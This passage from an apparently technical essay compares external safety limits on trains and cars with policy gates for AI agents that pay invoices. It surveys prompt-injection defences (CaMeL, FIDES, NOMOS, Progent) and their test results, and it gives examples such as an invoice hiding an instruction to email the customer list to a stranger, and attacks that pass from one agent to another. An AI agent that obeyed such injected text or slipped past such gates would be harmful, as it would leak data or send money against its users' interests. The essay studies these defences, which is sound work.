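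In other ways the gate's task is easier. It can check every detail of the proposed action exactly, and because a payment has no braking distance, it can refuse one at the last moment. A refusal leaves the money in the account, and the resulting harm is usually a delay or a late fee. But these limits work only if the agent has no other way to produce the same effect.

### Keeping injected text out of the plan

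CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, prevents text that an agent reads from adding steps to the agent's plan. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the invoice that Dana emailed yesterday, the plan comes from that request, and text in the email can't add steps to it.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the supplier and the amount, and makes the payment.
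2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the supplier and the amount.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against the company's policy. The policy might forbid sending customer data to anybody without permission to read it.

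An instruction hidden in the invoice to email the customer list to a stranger cannot add that step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the invoice. The instruction could still make the second model extract the wrong amount, so the company also needs rules about the values, such as the cap and the register.

The usual test set for such designs is AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and workplace messaging. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in its main configuration, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Across six model configurations, the drop in completion rate ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

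*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Each model faced 949 attacks. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9 per cent succeeded, nearly all of them against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When every agent used CaMeL, 0.2 per cent succeeded. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but this may only mean that the attacks were too weak, since attacks have succeeded against every leading model covered in other tests.

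Every attack that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. For instance, one agent copied text from a website into its instructions to a second agent, whose planning model treated the text as a trusted request. Each agent was secure by itself, but the messages between them did not carry the tags. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped all these attacks by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

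On another set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average. Policies about values, which these experiments did not use, could block more tasks.

Part of the loss in usefulness comes from tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as doing whatever an email requests. Costa and colleagues put 43.8 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks in this group. Their design, FIDES, labels data as trusted or untrusted and can block an action if untrusted text influenced the choice to take it. It stopped all the attacks, 152 of which had succeeded against an ordinary agent. But with GPT-4o, an older model, it completed only 52.5 per cent of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8 per cent for the ordinary agent.

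### Turning a written policy into a gate

NOMOS leaves the agent's planning unchanged and checks its tool calls. A language model reads the organisation's written policy in advance and proposes rules. Conventional code then repairs or discards unworkable rules and applies those that remain to every call, without using a model. The code accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an injected claim that "the user has approved this" has no effect. Similarly, a railway interlocking does not depend on what the driver thinks is ahead.

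For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the policy produced three rules. The agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. A new password must come from the user's own messages. The agent may make only changes that the user requested.

Yu and colleagues combined 16 banking tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination twice, for 288 trials. Without the gate, 134 attacks succeeded, or 46.5 per cent. With the gate, none did, although the agent still issued a call that served the attacker in 122 trials. When there was no attack, the agent completed 34 of 48 runs with the gate and 38 without it, a difference that chance could explain. In two runs, the gate refused payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. If a company used a supplier register, payments to each new supplier would likewise be refused until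 somebody checked the account and added it.

The gate did not stop every payment that an attack caused. In eight of the 288 trials, the agent sent money to somebody in the transaction history, which the rules allowed. With a second model, Llama 3.3, this happened in 11 of 140 trials and cost $41,250. Four $10,000 payments made up most of that, in a task where the user had only asked a question. A daily cap would have limited this loss, but none of the three rules depended on the amount.

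Errors in the rules can be as serious as errors in an interlocking's control table. One proposed rule required customers to log in before the agent used any tool, including the two that perform the login. When Yu and colleagues switched off the checks on proposed rules, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for a shop could not function. Correcting an error can also make an agent less useful. In AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks, correcting a rule that never took effect stopped the remaining attacks but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

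In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes new rules for each task and revises them as the agent works. A logic program checks whether each revision narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Revisions that narrow them take effect at once, while those that widen them need approval. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even with every widening approved automatically.

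When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tasks with another model, 16 of 288 attacks succeeded. Twelve of these exploited two requests to pay a bill, one of which said only to pay it "like last month". Neither request named the recipient's account, so rules based on the request could not restrict the payment to the correct account. A supplier register would provide that information.

A policy can also lack a rule it needs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports tests that inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Of 609 attacks, 18 succeeded. Four of those succeeded because the policy had no rule for a particular combination of actions.

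### What the gate cannot judge from a command

Suppose a registered cleaning firm bills the company for 40 hours when its staff worked 25. The amount is below the cap, the account is in the register, and a manager has recorded the work as done. The gate makes the payment, as its rules require. The cap and the register have limited the amount and the recipient, but they don't show whether the staff worked the hours billed or whether the company needed so much cleaning.

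| Visible in the command or the records | Depends on meaning or on facts outside the records |
|---|---|
| The supplier is in the register | The supplier did the work |
| The amount is below the cap | The price is reasonable |
| Nobody has paid this invoice number before | The invoice does not charge for old work under a new number |
| The email goes to an approved address | What the email says is true |
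| The agent may write to this file | The report in the file is accurate |

Aljumaily and colleagues found that the attacks that got past a good gate were of the second kind. They gave two small open models 13 tasks and made 156 attacks on each. The larger model proposed the attacker's action in 84 per cent of trials, but the strictest gate let only 12 attacks through. All 12 targeted the same task, in which the agent had permission to write a report and the attacker made it write a false one about pressure readings. They rated this harm at only 3 out of 10 because their scale is based on the tool the agent uses, not on what it writes. In a plant where staff act on such reports, the harm could be much greater.

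Engineers can sometimes replace a judgement about meaning with a comparison of data. Ordinary code could copy the pressure reading from the database into the report, so that the model could not change the figure. The company could also compare the cleaning firm's invoice with the building's electronic entry log, which would show that the cleaners were there for 25 hours, though not how well they cleaned.

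Human reviewers can stop some of the harmful actions that get past a gate, but they are a weaker safeguard on their own. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a fully compromised model got a harmful action past the strictest gate in 23.1 per cent of trials. The rate fell to 8.7 per cent when a person also reviewed actions that the agent proposed after reading untrusted text. Without a gate, a reviewer who missed one bad request in ten eventually approved a severe action in 92.6 per cent of trials, because the model kept submitting requests. Limiting the number of requests reduced this risk. The simulated reviewer's error rate was an assumption, so the percentages do not predict how real staff would perform.

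The reviewer also needs information that did not come through the agent. A manager who reads the agent's summary of the cleaning invoice has little reason to question the 40 hours until they check the entry log.

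## When a limit should come from outside the model, premise by premise

A movement authority, a geofence and a cap on payments all limit a system that engineers cannot fully check from the inside. The case for such limits rests on six premises:

1. The harm is so grave that testing alone cannot give enough assurance against it.
2. Engineers cannot assure the learned component to the level required.
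3. Engineers can define the hazard in quantities that a non-learned channel measures.
4. That channel is more trustworthy than the learned component and fails separately from it.
5. A safe action exists, and a guard using the channel can impose it.
6. The cost in money and lost service is acceptable.

If all six premises are true of a hazard, the limit on that hazard should come from outside the model. Learned software can still drive the train and look for dangers that the signalling does not detect. If any premise is false, the system may still be acceptable, but its developers have to justify it in some other way.

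### How rare the harm has to be

Bloomfield and Rushby trace the strictest targets to aviation's requirement that no catastrophic failure be expected during the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. Together, those aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights averaging about 90 minutes, so the permitted rate is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Cars have no agreed safety target. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, or about one every three million hours at an average of 30 mph. In Germany, about 3,200 people die in traffic each year. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought that even a tenth as many deaths from driverless cars, 320 a year, would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think it plausible that the public will demand driverless cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

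Testing is enough when the possible harm is mild. A hundred delivery robots that each run 3,000 hours a year log 300,000 hours in total. If none causes damage in that year, the rule of three supports a rate below one incident in 100,000 hours. That may satisfy a company whose robots can only do minor damage, such as knocking over a flowerpot, but the target for train protection is 10,000 times stricter.

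### Whether a learned component can earn enough trust

Bloomfield and Rushby take what they call the dependability perspective, in which developers trust learned components as little as possible and rely on simpler systems around them. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to make the learned component itself safe enough through careful training, analysis, testing and built-in restrictions.

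One argument for the dependability view is that engineers learn more from testing a system they already understand. Suppose analysis has made them 95 per cent confident that a conventional system has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect about another 10n hours without a failure. Without the analysis, the same record gives only even odds of another n hours. With the analysis, 10,000 hours of testing can therefore justify a first year in which a small fleet runs for 100,000 hours, and that year's record can help to justify the next. Early users bear more risk than later ones, but the analysis keeps that risk within an acceptable limit. Engineers have no comparable analysis of a large neural network.

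Repairs to a learned component are also harder to trust. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study commissioned by the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that correcting such a component means changing its data or its model, which alters its behaviour on every input, not just those it got wrong, and is likely to introduce new errors. In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that training suppresses many of a language model's harmful outputs but leaves huge numbers of individually rare defects. They call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and want developers to work on using AI safely instead of making AI itself safe.

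The best evidence for the trustworthiness view comes from driverless taxis. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Based on its figures, they had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. No outside channel reports where pedestrians are, so the cars' own perception is probably responsible for much of the difference.

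A study independent of the company supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found a crash rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can make the same calculation for them.

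At 30 mph, Waymo's cars would have taken about nine million hours to cover 271.3 million miles. Three serious crashes in that time is a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. The comparison is loose, because a SIL limits the dangerous failures of one function, many of which cause no crash, while Waymo's count includes crashes that other drivers caused. Even so, this record is far better than the weak assurance Bloomfield and Rushby associate with learned systems.

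Waymo's record is too short to show that its cars meet the strictest targets. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents over the same distance, too few to establish a difference in deaths. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars have fewer than one fatal accident per billion miles, Waymo would need three billion miles without a fatal accident, eleven times its total so far. The record also combines many software versions and excludes motorways and heavy snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. Those maps and Waymo's remote staff contribute to the result, so it does not measure learned perception alone.

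Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on the target. For a collision between trains, the limit of one failure in a billion hours is about 300 times lower than Waymo's rate of serious crashes, and no learned system has a record showing that it meets that limit. If the target is to injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, the evidence now favours the trustworthiness view.

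According to Adelard, developers can justify a learned component by arguing that it prevents more serious risks than it creates, and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A city could accept driverless taxis on this basis even though no outside channel limits their collisions with pedestrians. A railway could not use the same argument to remove effective train protection, because the new risk would be larger than the one it replaced.

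### Finding something to measure

Some hazards can be described by a few numbers. Adelard's examples include capping a program's output at a fixed value and physically preventing a valve from opening too far. Engineers then have to show that every permitted combination of values is safe, not just each value on its own. Suppose a learned program controls two valves that supply cooling water, and either may close as long as the other stays open. A separate limit on each valve would allow both to close together. An interlock that reads both positions would prevent this without anyone having to predict what the program will do.

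Adelard points out that bounds like these would make even a random number generator safe. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the learned program does the job better than a conventional one.

If engineers cannot measure the hazard, they may be able to measure the conditions under which the model works. For example, a light meter can show whether a depot is bright enough for a camera to detect a person. A conventional program could then stop the vehicles whenever the light fell below the level at which developers had tested the camera. For this reason, Adelard suggests installing extra lighting and monitoring it.

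This guards only against darkness. The camera software may still miss somebody in an unusual position, and no simple instrument can detect that an image differs from those used in training. Software can look for unfamiliar images, but it has to learn what a familiar image looks like from the training data. Adelard advises developers not to rely heavily on such software.

### Keeping the channel better than the model

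A railway gets the protection its engineers designed only if staff find faults in the equipment quickly. Suppose dangerous faults appear in a guard at a rate of λ per hour and stay hidden until the next test, and that staff test the guard every T hours. On average, a fault stays hidden for half that interval, so the share of time for which the guard does not work is about

λT/2

If λ is 10⁻⁸ and staff test the guard once a year (every 8,760 hours), it is out of action for about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. Daily testing reduces this to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, a 365-fold improvement with the same equipment. Maintenance can also raise λ, as it did at Fort Totten, where a crew's work on a track circuit set off the fault that hid a train five days later.

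Besides tests, safety performance indicators can reveal a deteriorating channel. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these measurements, which give warning before a critical safety claim fails. For example, a car might have to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, and if the whole fleet does, the design or its safety argument may be at fault. A lasting fall in a track circuit's voltage, like the one at Adamuz, could be such an indicator.

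The channel also has to fail independently of the model. Engineers can check this by listing what the two share, including power, position data, databases and maintenance staff. A confidence score from the model is not a separate channel. Adelard warns that such a score is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations.

A guard needs to be better than the model only at enforcing the limit. ETCS stops trains that would have stopped safely by themselves, so a good driver may judge many individual stops more accurately, but ETCS is much less likely to let a train run past its limit. An out-of-date speed map in a car may fail even this test, because it can permit a speed that a camera would correctly reject.

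### Imposing a safe action

For many learned systems, no conventional program can take over the whole task. Adelard therefore expects most of them to hand control to a person when a monitor detects a problem. This works only if the person can recognise what is wrong and bring the system to a safe state in time. If someone supervising a car at 30 mph needs ten seconds to understand an alarm, the car travels about 134 metres before they act.

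When a system plans a long series of actions, each step may look harmless, so a monitor that checks only the present state may not detect the danger until the system is already in it. If the task is not urgent, engineers can first test the whole plan on a digital twin, a simulation that matches the real equipment. The learned program can then fail often without doing harm, but only if the simulation reliably rejects bad plans. If it sometimes accepts one, repeated attempts would eventually get a bad plan through.

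### What the limit costs

The United States has spent heavily on outside limits for trains. *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report, gives an official estimate of about $14 billion for some 60,000 miles of track, or $233,000 a mile. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004) had found that the costs exceeded the direct safety benefits, and Congress made the system compulsory four years later. According to Ellig, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the hearings and committee reports on the law do not analyse how serious the safety problem was, what caused it, or the benefits and costs of other solutions.

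The cost per life saved is high because Positive Train Control does not address the most common causes of death. Of the 7,695 people who died on American railways in the ten years to February 2016, 4,458 were trespassing and 2,838 were at level crossings, which leaves 399 others. If the system prevented every death in this remaining group, it would save about 800 lives in twenty years, at $17.5 million each before maintenance. The real cost per life is higher, because many of the 399 did not die in collisions or derailments.

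This calculation leaves out injuries, damage and rare disasters. In 2005 a freight train ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. Chlorine gas escaped from one wagon, killing nine people and forcing 5,400 from their homes for two weeks. Railways can also misjudge rare events. Based on a risk analysis, Amtrak, the national passenger operator, had left automatic train control off one stretch of track in Philadelphia. In 2015 a train entered a 50 mph curve there at 106 mph, and eight passengers died.

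The calculation is also based on human drivers. The camera-driven policy from the earlier examples would dangerously misread a signal about once in 5,000 hours, so train protection would prevent far more accidents than it does with human drivers. A railway that already has protection can use it to limit a learned driver at little extra cost. On a line without protection, the railway would have to include it in the cost of automation.

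Needless stops are another drawback. If 1,000 trains each carry 300 passengers and make one needless ten-minute stop a month, passengers lose 600,000 hours a year. Some may switch to driving, which is more dangerous. In 1998, the Federal Railroad Administration similarly warned that expensive train control could lead to service cuts and push passengers onto less safe transport.

Tighter limits can also remove the reason for using a learned system. Engineers could allow the system to act only on inputs they had already tested, but Adelard points out that handling new inputs is one of its main benefits.

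### Learned layers in front of a crude guard

Developers can reduce needless interventions by placing a learned safety system between the driving software and a simple emergency guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car whose driving software classifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard, which cannot classify objects, would brake hard at the last moment. A learned safety system that, like the guard, treats the object as unidentified could change lanes well before then.

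Their report describes eight arrangements. In the table, a "backup" is a conventional guard that engineers can assure.

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure it? | Main weakness or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and driving, with no guard | No | Nothing catches an error |
| A guard that shares the driver's local model | No | An object missing from the model is missing for both |
| A guard with its own learned perception | No | Both perception systems may miss the same object |
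| Two perception systems building one local model, with a guard | Weakly | Combining them can introduce errors |
| A backup alone | Yes, for the hazards it covers | It may intervene often and harshly |
| A backup behind a guard that shares the driver's model | Yes, for those hazards | The guard catches some bad decisions early |
| A backup behind two perception systems and a guard | Yes, for those hazards | The backup should have to act less often |
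| The same, with several backups for different conditions | Yes, if the selection is also assured | Each backup can suit its conditions |

The last arrangement might use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic. On a fast road, it might switch to conventional software that uses cameras to look further ahead and slows the car. The component that chooses between these backups must be dependable, because choosing the wrong one could leave the car unprotected.

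Suppose the driving software alone would need the backup once in 100 hours, and the backup fails on one such occasion in 10,000. The car then has a dangerous failure once in a million hours. If a learned safety system deals with 99 per cent of these occasions early, the backup has to act only once in 10,000 hours. Dangerous failures fall to one in 100 million hours only if the backup still fails on just one in 10,000 of the remaining occasions.

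That conclusion holds only if the remaining occasions are no harder for the backup than the others. If the safety system misses the same low, dark objects that the backup misses, it removes only the easy cases, and the car still has a dangerous failure once in a million hours. This is a good reason to base the safety claim on the backup alone, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, and to claim only that the learned layer makes emergency braking rare enough to tolerate. Developers can check how rare it is in ordinary service, because a fleet that runs 300,000 hours a year would record about 30 interventions.

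Frequent hard braking could also cause rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS findings, reports that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's driverless cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars. Sophisticated driving software can therefore avoid this side effect. To get the same benefit with a backup in place, developers have to design the layers together. The driving software has to account for what would trigger the backup, and it may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre that the backup would interrupt.

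### The premises applied to four hazards

| Premise | Collision between trains | Train hitting a person | Car speeding | Wrong payment by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone is not enough | True | True on fast lines that people can reach | True for deaths | True for large sums |
| The learned component cannot reach the required level | True | True for the SIL 3 target discussed earlier | Depends on the target | True, because hidden instructions can still mislead models |
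| A non-learned channel can measure the hazard | True | False on most open lines | True for the legal limit, false for a safe speed in fog | True for the amount and recipient, false for the quality of the work |
| The channel is better and fails separately | True if staff maintain it | No suitable channel | Partly, because maps go out of date | True if the agent cannot edit the records |
| A guard can impose a safe action | Brake, except when a burning train must leave a tunnel | Brake, though often too late | Slow down gradually | Refuse the payment |
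| The cost is acceptable | Yes where protection exists, uncertain on quiet lines | Fences and platform doors suit metros but few main lines | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the limit | Outside the model | Learned detection, with barriers where practical | Outside for the legal limit, with perception allowed only to lower it | Outside for the amount and recipient, with people checking the rest |

When the hazard is a person on the track, the argument fails at the third premise, and stronger evidence for the other premises would not fix that. The railway has to keep people off the line, run trains slowly, rely on learned detection or accept some risk.

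A car needs two speed limits. Stored data can supply the legal maximum, while the perception system has to determine whether fog or a child near the kerb requires a lower speed. If the perception system could also raise the maximum, one misread sign would remove the limit set from outside the model.

The company can choose how much harm the invoice-paying agent could still do. It could set the daily cap at a sum it can afford to lose and require a person to approve anything above it. Testing and ordinary audits may then be enough for payments below the cap, as long as the company also limits the monthly total.
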